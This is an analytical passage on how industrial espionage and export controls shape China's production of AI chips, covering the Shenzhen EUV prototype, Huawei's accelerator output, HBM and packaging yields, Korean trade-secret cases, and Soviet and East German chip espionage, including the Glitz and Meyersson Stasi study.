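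This case is not known to have led to a product either. Russia could not have copied ASML's best machines, since its own lithography programme had only recently produced a machine for 350 nm chips, a generation from the mid-1990s. Advice on which older machines to buy and how to arrange them in a production line would have been easier to use.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They finished it in early 2025, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor. It could produce EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

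Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. They said this would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' close knowledge of the technology. Many of the engineers were recently retired and born in China. They worked under false names, and one got a false identity card along with his signing bonus. Another recruit to China's wider effort, Lin Nan, once headed light source technology at ASML. His team at a research institute in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

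ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The project instead salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer. It also used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk, and received bonuses when they succeeded.

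It is hard to say how much of this was theft. ASML's former employees remain bound by confidentiality clauses, so sharing its secrets would break their contracts even if they took no documents. Buying a used part may violate export rules, depending on the part and the seller. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against the engineers.

The project had the most trouble with the mirrors. Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because researchers could not get optics like those from Zeiss. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state research institute, found a way to feed the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work. The ASML veterans could have explained what the mirrors had to do, but most had probably never polished mirrors themselves.

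By August 2026 the prototype still had not made any chips, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture (2026), in *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*. That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15 W prototype EUV light source. It said 90% of the source was Chinese-made, but mass production was three to five years away, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

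### From making light to making chips

A light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and 15 W is far less than commercial machines use. ASML's NXE:3400C, an early commercial machine, had a source of about 250 W and could expose 136 wafers an hour, according to ASML. If the exposure rate fell in proportion to the light, a machine with a 15 W source could expose about eight wafers an hour.

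Breakdowns reduce output further. Suppose each wafer must go through the machine 20 times, once for each EUV layer of the chip. If the ASML machine runs 90% of the time, it can complete the EUV layers of about 147 wafers a day. If the 15 W machine runs 30% of the time, it can complete about three. These running times are illustrative, but new light sources tend to be unreliable. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once its light source was powerful and reliable enough and did not cause too much contamination.

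Printing a pattern would not prove much either. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says South Korea could make a similar claim, because the Korean company Esol has built an EUV source for inspection machines and printed a pattern. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn and reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions. But Western companies and governments have their own reasons to describe the gap as wide. Few outsiders, moreover, expected China to have a working light source in a full prototype by 2025.

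ASML's own history shows how long the later stages can take. The company built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. In 2008 AMD and its partners produced a working test chip with one layer printed by EUV, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale in quantity until 2019. The power of ASML's light sources rose from roughly 10 W in 2011 to 250 W in about 2017.

### Software and simpler machines

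Stolen software is easier to use than stolen drawings. A company can copy it in minutes, run it on ordinary computers without needing mirrors or lasers, and compare its results with those of the original. OPC software still has to be adjusted to each factory's machines and light-sensitive coatings using measurements from real wafers, but a customer such as Samsung can supply the measurements.

Machines that clean, etch or coat wafers are easier to copy than lithography machines because they need fewer parts that only one company can make. In 2022 South Korean prosecutors accused former employees of Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, of using stolen designs to build 14 wafer-cleaning machines and selling them to Chinese customers for about 71 billion won ($55 million). Courts later convicted them. Chinese companies have become strong in etching and deposition machines, though there is no evidence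 that theft accounts for most of their success. Many of their engineers had worked for American equipment makers, and Chinese factories wanted local suppliers.

DUV lithography falls in between. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) writes that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. But James reports that Chinese toolmakers aim to make only about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

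The optics may be part of the reason. China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that depends on such lenses can build only as many machines as it can find lenses for. Chinese engineers have had plenty of chances to take lenses apart, since ASML has sold DUV machines in China for many years, but they can't learn how to grind a lens just by looking at a finished one.

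### How many years theft could save

Stolen files might save several years of software development. XTAL had a product to sell within two years, and even experienced engineers would probably have needed longer without ASML's code and manuals. A complete set of drawings for a cleaning or etching machine could also save a year or more, if the thief could buy the parts.

How much time stolen files would save on an EUV machine depends mainly on the mirrors and the light source. Suppose a Chinese team needs ten years to design the machine and get its parts to work together, or six with ASML's files. Suppose also that learning to make good enough mirrors, which can happen at the same time, takes nine years. The files would cut four years from the design work but deliver the machine only one year sooner, because the mirrors would still take nine. They would save more time if China could buy the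 mirrors or already knew how to make them.

Recruited engineers have probably helped the Shenzhen project more than stolen files have. The project had a prototype making light within about six years of the start of China's recruitment drive in 2019, with the help of published research and ASML's parts. If it produces working chips in 2030 and then takes as long as ASML did to get from a test chip to volume production, it will reach volume production in 2041. If it takes half as long, it will get there in about 2035 or 2036. Stolen ASML files might bring either date forward by one to three years, but this is a guess, because nobody outside the project knows which problems are holding it up. Knowledge from Zeiss about making mirrors could save more time.

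## What limits China's output of AI chips in 2026

While engineers work on the EUV prototype, China makes its AI chips on the machines it already has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, most of them several times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's biggest shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, so a theft that helped a Chinese memory maker would probably add more accelerators in the short term than one that improved SMIC's logic process.

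### Chips and computing power

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, can do about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 can do 6.75 times as many 4-bit calculations a second as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the 960, by three quarters of a year, but it admits that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

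To compare total output, Epoch AI converts every chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Huawei's 2026 production comes to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is 6%. In practice it may be lower, because Huawei's software is less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

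Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which puts the national total at the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s. The number of chips is less certain, but China probably makes around two million accelerators in 2026. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 that year, although Tom's Hardware cautioned that this depended on SMIC's capacity and the supply of memory.

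Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources, who said in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend products. Each 910C contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, so 1.6 million would make at most 800,000 910Cs. The Decoder, a news site, cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make two million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That range excludes Huawei's new 950PR, which seems to use no HBM, and any chips that use foreign memory.

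The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, examined whether Huawei could make up for weak chips by producing more of them. It assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, a figure it called very aggressive, and calculated that they would still provide only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI reached 1.5 million by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the figures were independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs. If Huawei misses its plan, both figures are too high.

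### Logic wafers and yield

SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process about 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Huawei gets 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon 11%, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. If both sources are right, Huawei has about 26,000 wafers a month for accelerators and phone processors combined.

Neither SMIC nor CXMT has published the relevant yields, so all the figures are second-hand. For SMIC, Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* repeats a Financial Times report. Two Wccftech articles, including *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, give bank analysts' estimates, and TrendForce has made its own. The memory figures come from a Reuters report summarised in Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026).

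| Product or process | Yield | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C on SMIC's N+2 | Nearly 40% in early 2025 | Unnamed industry sources |
| Ascend chips at SMIC | About 30% in 2025 | Analysts at Morgan Stanley and Mizuho |
| SMIC's N+3 and N+4 | About 20% | TrendForce analysts |
| CXMT's HBM3E | 20% to 30% in October 2026 | Two people familiar with the matter |
| SK Hynix's HBM3E | About 70% in October 2026 | The same two people |

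The 40% figure may not describe SMIC very well. Analysts who took apart a 910C found logic dies made by TSMC, so SMIC did not make some of the chips that Huawei sold as its yields improved.

The 20% yield is hard to interpret without a chip size. If it refers to a 1.4 cm² phone processor, the same defect density would leave only about 1% of the 950's dies working, since each measures roughly 4 cm². If it refers to the 950's dies, about 57% of those phone processors would work. Huawei plans to ship hundreds of thousands of 950s, which makes the second reading more likely.

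Even a 20% yield should give Huawei enough logic dies. A wafer holds about 140, so 28 would work, enough for 14 accelerators. If a fifth of those fail in packaging, about 11 are left. At that rate, making the 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI estimates would take about 8,000 wafers a month, less than a third of Huawei's share. This fits SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. But the 60,000 wafers include older 7 nm lines, and SMIC may have much less capacity for N+3, the process the 950 uses.

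Other Chinese designers are worse off than Huawei. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than design ability. Both views can be right, because Huawei has the largest allocation and the other companies have to share what remains. The newsletter Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that Huawei had three factories under construction, which together would have more capacity than SMIC then had on comparable lines.

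Huawei has also made its dies smaller. The 910C uses two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, and the 950 uses two of about 4 cm² each. If 40% of the larger dies worked, about 58% of the smaller ones would work with the same process. Huawei gave up some computing power per chip in exchange for this higher yield.

SMIC's recruits from TSMC may have brought its first 7 nm chip forward by up to two years, but theft is not known to have helped SMIC at this node. TSMC's newest recipes would be of limited use to SMIC now because they rely on EUV machines. Records from TSMC's first 7 nm process, which did not use EUV, or from Intel's 10 nm process would be more useful. Intel printed its finest wires by dividing each line into four, as SMIC now seems to do, and took years to raise its yield. Stolen records of Intel's troubleshooting might help SMIC avoid some of the same faults.

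If such records raised SMIC's yield on the 950 from 20% to 40%, each wafer would provide twice as many working dies, but Huawei would have no memory for most of the extra ones. In 2026, the main benefit would be freeing wafers for phones and for designers such as Cambricon, which would need memory too.

### High-bandwidth memory

Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably use ordinary memory from CXMT. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

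Chinese companies bought most of the stockpile lawfully. They acquired about 13 million stacks before American restrictions took effect, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder. Samsung reportedly shipped seven million in the last month before the restrictions, 3.5 times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in all of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share by the end of the year.

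Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed its own HBM3 to the second half of 2026. CXMT then moved on to the next generation, HBM3E, and has begun making it in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, despite poor yield.

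Stacking makes yield problems worse because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If the reported yields refer to stacks of eight DRAM chips, a yield of 25% would mean that each layer has an 84% chance of surviving, while SK Hynix's 70% would mean about 96%. CXMT would have to cut its losses per layer from 16% to about 4% to match SK Hynix.

Past theft has probably eased the memory shortage more than any other limit. CXMT's DRAM business grew out of a process that South Korean prosecutors say it copied from Samsung, and CXMT is the likely source of memory for up to 990,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. If the copied process saved CXMT two to three years, Huawei would have had to find much of this memory elsewhere without it. Huawei might have found enough for the 950PR, since ordinary memory is easier to buy through intermediaries than HBM, but the Chinese HBM would have been much harder to replace.

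The benefit may also spread to other companies. The Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with three other memory makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. One of them, XMC, already makes a little HBM.

A new theft could help with stacking. SK Hynix solders all the chips in a stack at once, then fills the gaps with liquid resin, which also carries away heat. The chips are thinner than a human hair and warp easily, so the temperatures, timing and resin all matter. If stolen settings doubled CXMT's yield, and if Huawei had enough logic dies and packaging, Chinese HBM could support another 240,000 accelerators a year at the 2026 level. That would add about 14% to Huawei's computing power, an increase equal to only 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

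CXMT could also make more HBM without learning anything new, by shifting more of its factory capacity to it. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use about 30,000 of its roughly 350,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. One reason not to move faster is that ordinary DRAM is very profitable at the moment. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times what it had been a year earlier, partly because a shortage had pushed up prices (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

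### Korean cases involving HBM

Several leak cases have involved SK Hynix. In one, a Chinese employee printed about 3,000 pages on solving manufacturing problems shortly before she joined Huawei in 2022. A South Korean trial court sentenced her to 18 months in prison and fined her 20 million won (about $14,000) in November 2024. Troubleshooting records like these could help a company whose HBM stacks keep failing, though the documents were not specifically about HBM.

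In May 2025 prosecutors indicted another former SK Hynix employee, who had worked at its Chinese subsidiary and was looking for a job at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. They said he had taken about 11,000 photographs of technical documents and removed confidentiality markings from some of them. Most of the material was about image sensors, but some covered hybrid bonding, which joins chips by pressing their copper pads directly together. Nobody has publicly linked the photographs to a Huawei product.

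Hybrid bonding would not have increased Huawei's 2026 output much. The HBM that CXMT is trying to make can use tiny solder bumps instead. Huawei needs hybrid bonding for LogicFolding, its plan to stack one logic die on top of another, but the first Ascend chip to use it is not due until 2030. Huawei could also learn hybrid bonding from YMTC, a Chinese flash memory maker that already uses it in its products.

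In the third case, a former SK Hynix researcher who had worked on HBM design joined the American company Micron despite a two-year non-compete agreement. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there until the agreement expired that July, or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. By then Micron had announced volume production of its HBM3E, so the order came too late to delay that product.

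### Packaging

Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of Huawei's packages work. Each failed package wastes HBM as well as logic dies, so raising the figure to 90% would let Huawei make 12.5% more accelerators from the same memory. A small improvement in packaging could therefore raise output more than a large improvement in SMIC's yield.

China has decades of experience in packaging. Foreign chip companies have long sent work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, although much of it was simpler than joining HBM to a large accelerator. China can also still buy most of the machines for packaging. The United States controls the tools that fill the vertical connections between stacked chips with metal, and some of the tools that etch the holes for those connections, but Epoch AI lists bonding and alignment machines as uncontrolled.

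Packaging is a good target for theft because a Chinese company with TSMC's packaging recipe could buy many of the machines TSMC uses, and would have less to adapt than SMIC would with a TSMC logic recipe. No public case shows that such a theft has increased Huawei's output.

Producing working packages will become harder as Huawei puts more silicon in each one, especially if it stacks dies without testing them first. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the 137 mm² phone chips made with a given process work. If the same process were used to make two-die stacks, about 50% of the stacks would work with dies of that size, but only around 1% would with 800 mm² dies, before counting any bonding failures.

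### Machines and spare parts

SMIC's 7 nm lines depend on foreign machines, most of which it bought before export controls tightened. The machines need new parts, software updates and visits from their manufacturers' engineers. Since October 2022, American rules have barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from some Chinese factories soon after the rules took effect.

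In May 2025 SMIC told investors that an incident during annual maintenance had hurt its yields. An unsigned report reposted in the internet forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* put the losses at about 6% in the second quarter and attributed them to a lack of skill in maintaining Western equipment. The report is too weak a source to establish the cause, but maintenance problems can reduce a factory's output even if its process recipe is perfect.

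The Semes case shows that people can build working cleaning machines from stolen designs. Drawings could similarly help a Chinese supplier make replacements for worn parts, and simple parts such as seals and valves would be easiest. A factory can also buy a second-hand machine and use its parts immediately.

### What export controls block

Export controls and theft affect different things. Controls take away machines, components and foreign production, while theft mostly supplies knowledge.

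| Step | What the controls block | What China can still get | What a new theft could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | EUV machines and many orders at foreign foundries | Older machines it already owns | Better yield without EUV |
| HBM | Sales of advanced HBM | Smuggled stacks and the last of the stockpile | Better yield in stacking |
| Packaging | Some tools for vertical connections | Most bonding and alignment machines | Recipes for those machines |
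| Machines and parts | Advanced machines and American servicing | Second-hand machines and parts | Drawings of parts |

Getting around export controls has brought faster results than stealing knowledge. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through the chip designer Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The wafers carried finished logic dies that Huawei could put into accelerators within months, whereas a stolen TSMC manufacturing process of the same value would have taken years to adapt.

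Smuggled goods run out, unlike the output of a working manufacturing process. Smuggling would also have to grow enormously to narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

Until 19 November 2026, foreign foundries could make chips for Chinese designers without a US licence if they confirmed that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A US rule that took effect that day ended this for chips at 16 nm and below, including many for phones and cars, unless the US government has already ruled a particular chip exempt. The rule also requires licences for Chinese companies to use AI chips remotely on a large scale, and for sales of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.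 *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (郑, 2026) reports market talk that TSMC has paused the affected orders, though TSMC had not confirmed this.

Chip designers that lose access to TSMC or Samsung will have to turn to SMIC and the few other Chinese foundries with advanced lines. Logic wafers could then become scarcer for everyone except Huawei. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* quotes industry insiders who say the effect on supply depends on enforcement and on how much work Chinese foundries can take on.

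Export controls can make theft more attractive, because a company that cannot legally buy HBM has more reason to steal the method for making it, especially when smuggled HBM costs several times the normal price. But the controls did not create the problem. SMIC's managers were asking for TSMC's process flows in the early 2000s, and CXMT's alleged plan to take Samsung's recipe dates from 2016, long before either company faced serious restrictions.

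Export controls also make some secrets less valuable, such as recipes that need EUV machines. This probably shifts theft towards HBM stacking, packaging, machine parts and ways to raise yields on older equipment. It is hard to tell whether theft has increased overall, since more prosecutions may only mean the police are looking harder.

### Slower progress or more self-reliance

Supporters of the controls point to how far China lags. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls have left SMIC stuck at 7 nm, and that Huawei's computing power will fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 even on generous assumptions. Epoch AI also concludes that the controls have made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete. China's position in trade talks supports this view. According to The Decoder, Chinese negotiators have pushed for looser restrictions on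 HBM, the part Huawei is shortest of.

Opponents argue that the controls guarantee Chinese suppliers a market. Geopolitechs describes a possible "de-Nvidia-fication", in which Chinese developers get used to local chips and software and have no reason to switch back. American Affairs (2026) argues that China's chipmaking equipment industry has already matured and will dramatically affect the global market by the end of the decade. In the Chinese state media article *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), industry observers call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls.

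Investors seem to expect both effects. Shares in several Chinese AI chip designers fell sharply after the November rule, and Biren lost almost a quarter of its value in one day. By 1 December, shares in Chinese makers of memory, packaging and chipmaking equipment had risen, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

The financial results that state media cite are weaker evidence. CXMT's revenue rose largely because it had more capacity and DRAM prices were high. SMIC's record quarter owed much to demand for power-management, memory and controller chips, which are not AI accelerators. The Chinese government was also funding domestic chipmaking well before the controls began, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

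In 2026 export controls almost certainly reduce the number of AI chips China can make, because Huawei would have more accelerators if it could buy HBM and use TSMC. Their effect in the 2030s is less certain and depends on whether Chinese suppliers use their protected market to catch up. Lifting the controls might not end China's push for self-reliance. The United States now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 on condition that the chips stay in China, but the Chinese government has told companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad, Tom's Hardware reports.

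## What Cold War espionage did for Soviet and East German chips

The Soviet bloc also had to make chips under Western export controls. Soon after the Second World War, the United States and its allies began restricting sales of militarily useful technology to communist countries, coordinating the controls through a committee known as CoCom. The Soviet Union and East Germany used spies and smugglers to get what they could not buy. Both stayed well behind the West in chips, although East Germany would probably have fallen further behind without its spies.

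### Soviet copies of American chips

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (March 1985) compared when similar American and Soviet products first reached customers. The CIA had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, and believed that Soviet engineers had modelled many, and probably most, of them on American chips. The copies it charted appeared four to seven years after the originals. For example, the Soviet version of an AMD chip appeared six years after the original, and the version of a Motorola chip seven years after.

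Soviet engineers had to adapt American designs to Soviet manufacturing processes, so their chips were not exact copies. Modern designers have the same problem when they move a layout to another foundry. Soviet design institutes were also separate from the factories and coordinated poorly with them, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before a factory could make it.

Most of the Soviet types were bit-slice chips. Each handles only a few bits of a number, so a computer needs several side by side to do the work of one processor. A single-chip processor is cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but it is harder to make. The CIA concluded that Soviet designers had turned to bit-slice chips because Soviet manufacturing was weak. Huawei made a similar compromise when it gave its newest accelerators smaller dies.

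Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000 chips. It thought this low volume might be holding back Soviet manufacturing. Large American producers said that much of their high yield came from making so many chips, because that quickly showed them which steps ruined the most. A Soviet factory with low output would find its faults more slowly, even with a stolen chip design, so its yield would stay low and it would have fewer good chips to ship.

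Soviet memory chips were three to five years behind by date of first delivery, but the CIA judged that the gap would be at least several years longer if volume and quality were counted. It expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind during the 1980s despite continuing to acquire Western technology, both legally and illegally. However, it thought that acquiring complete factories or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap, "at least temporarily".

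### The memory plant in Yerevan

The Soviet Union had already bought one such factory. In the 1970s it ordered a plant from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on thin wires instead of on chips. The company handed over the finished plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, in December 1976, and supplied enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicates. The buyers had more than a thief normally gets, because they had the right machines, full instructions and a supplier that had agreed to help.

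The plant had a rated capacity of 120 million bits a year, more than the plated-wire plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of the 180 million it could have made at full capacity. New factories usually start slowly, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such low output. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet base metals, not to the Japanese equipment. It does not say who reached that conclusion, and the Japanese supplier would have had an obvious reason to blame the metal. If that explanation is right, the plant needed better materials, which neither the machines nor the documents could provide.

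The technology was also going out of date. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the plant. Plated wire cost about a dollar a bit, while most other kinds of memory cost pennies or less. It still had military uses because it kept data without power and withstood radiation. The United States used it in some nuclear missiles.

### A more alarming account

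*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper that the US Office of the Secretary of Defense issued six months after the CIA's assessment, described much larger Soviet gains. It reported that the Soviet Union had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, "particularly microelectronics". In the early 1980s, Western documents and equipment helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. A government body called the Military Industrial Commission gathered requests from the weapons industries and passed more than 3,500 a year to the KGB and other agencies, which met about a third of them.

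One request was for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet engineers got the machine and copied its design concepts, which saved several hundred man-years of work, according to the white paper. The calendar time saved depends on the size of the team: 300 man-years would be six years of work for 50 engineers but two for 150. A tester identifies faulty chips, but the factory still has to find out why it is making them.

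The white paper was meant to build support for tighter security and export controls, which was a reason to stress the losses. Some of the underlying figures came from Soviet ministries, which reported their savings to the officials who had paid for the technology. A project could count as having benefited even if it had gained very little. The CIA had also arranged for some of what the agencies collected to be sabotaged, so not all of it was useful.

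The two documents conflict less than they seem to, because the CIA was mainly comparing civilian computers and the white paper was mainly about weapons. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for important military and civilian projects that needed only a few. A missile programme needs only a small number of chips, so it can be supplied even if the factory discards most of its output. The white paper also admitted that the Soviet Union was unlikely to reduce its dependence on Western technology before the end of the century without falling further behind.

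### What a constant lag costs

Suppose that the leader's performance doubles every T years and a rival is always L years behind. The rival's performance, as a fraction of the leader's, is

R = 2^(−L/T)

A rival six years behind in a technology that doubles in performance every two years has 2^(−3), or one eighth, of the leader's performance. The second column of the table uses that doubling rate. The third uses the faster pace of Nvidia's accelerators from 2020 to 2024, about 64% a year.

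| Years behind | Share of leader's performance, doubling every two years | Share of leader's performance, growing 64% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 4 | 25% | 14% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 8 | 6% | 2% |

The rival in this example has to improve as fast as the leader just to stay six years behind, so its chips become 64 times as powerful in 12 years. If a theft cuts the rival's lag from eight years to six, its chips' performance doubles immediately but is still only an eighth of the leader's. The theft would look like a great success judged by the rival's own progress, but might hardly be noticeable in the remaining gap.

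The gap in total computing power can be much larger than the gap per chip, because the rival may also make fewer chips. If its chips are an eighth as powerful as the leader's and it makes a hundredth as many, it adds 1/800 as much computing power.

### The Stasi's index of stolen information

Soviet records of this kind do not show what would have happened without espionage. East Germany offers better evidence because the foreign intelligence branch of its secret police, the Stasi, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical information it received from the West. The index survived the state's collapse by luck. Glitz and Meyersson used the index in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017) to estimate how much espionage had helped East German industry.

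The index lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, received between 1968 and 1989. The typical informant delivered four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. Stasi staff had labelled each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors and could assign 151,627 items to a sector. About two-thirds of those concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

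A chart in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) shows that East German output of microcomputers closely tracked the number of items of information about microcomputers and certain foreign microprocessors. This does not prove that the information affected output, because state companies often sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted and may have asked for more when they were already planning to expand.

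Glitz and Meyersson therefore compared many sectors over time. They measured total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the number of workers and the amount of capital do not explain. Their main equation has this form:

change in gap = ρ × information + η × patent gap − θ × starting gap + sector effect + year effect + error

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and the equation models its change over three years. "Information" is the number of items the Stasi received in the previous three years per million euros of East German output. The patent gap is a rough measure of the difference in the two countries' own research. The equation includes the starting gap because sectors that are far behind tend to catch up faster. Sector effects account for lasting differences between sectors, and year effects account for events that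 affected all sectors at once.

The estimate of ρ was −0.049, which means that the productivity gap between West and East Germany tended to shrink after more information arrived. One standard deviation of information was about 1.4 items per million euros. Multiplying the two gives −0.069, so that much extra information reduced the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7%.

### Testing whether espionage was the cause

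The Stasi might have sent more spies into sectors where East Germany expected to fall behind, or where it was about to catch up. Either would distort the estimate. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used instruments, which are sources of variation in the information that the Stasi's current plans should not have affected.

The first instrument used informants who were already active in 1970. Glitz and Meyersson predicted how much information each sector would have received if these informants had kept the same specialities, regardless of what the Stasi later wanted. The second used productive informants who stopped delivering, perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. A sector that lost such a source received less information for reasons that probably had little to do with East German plans. The two instruments gave estimates of −0.066 and −0.121, both larger in magnitude than the main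 estimate.

They also checked 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information. None caught up with West Germany to a statistically significant degree in the sectors where the Stasi had collected the most information. This makes it less likely that West German industry was simply slowing down in those sectors.

The results are still less certain than they first appear, because they cover only 16 sectors. In the online appendix to the 2020 version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson use a test designed for small numbers of groups. If espionage had no effect, an estimate as large as the main one would occur about 3% of the time. For the estimates that use the two instruments, the figures are 23% and 14%. The main estimate also stops being statistically significant if they measure information per worker instead of per euro of output, or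 look at five-year changes in productivity instead of three-year ones. Espionage probably helped, but the study cannot establish precisely how much.

### A few valuable items

Most of the information seems to have been of little use. The Stasi began grading items in 1980 and gave the top grade to only 2.8% of those it graded. In the 2017 paper's estimates, each top-graded item narrowed the gap about 70 times as much as an average item, and items with the next two grades had no clear effect.

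Items with a low grade also appeared to help, which doesn't fully fit the pattern. The Stasi had graded only 40% of the items, and Glitz and Meyersson filled in many of the missing grades from each informant's record. But it makes sense that a few documents would matter far more than the rest. CXMT, for example, reportedly got the steps of Samsung's process from 12 handwritten pages.

The gains were also larger in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson divided the data into four groups by the size of the starting gap. ρ was −0.388 in the group with the smallest gap and −0.032, which was not statistically significant, in the group with the largest. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use what they received, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity.

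### The electronics result

In 1989 West German productivity in computers, electronics and office machines was 5.16 times East German productivity. The 2017 paper estimates that without espionage it would have been 6.62 times, which implies that espionage raised East German productivity in this sector by about 28%. But in 1972 the ratio had been 4.76, so East Germany fell further behind in electronics even though the Stasi concentrated on it.

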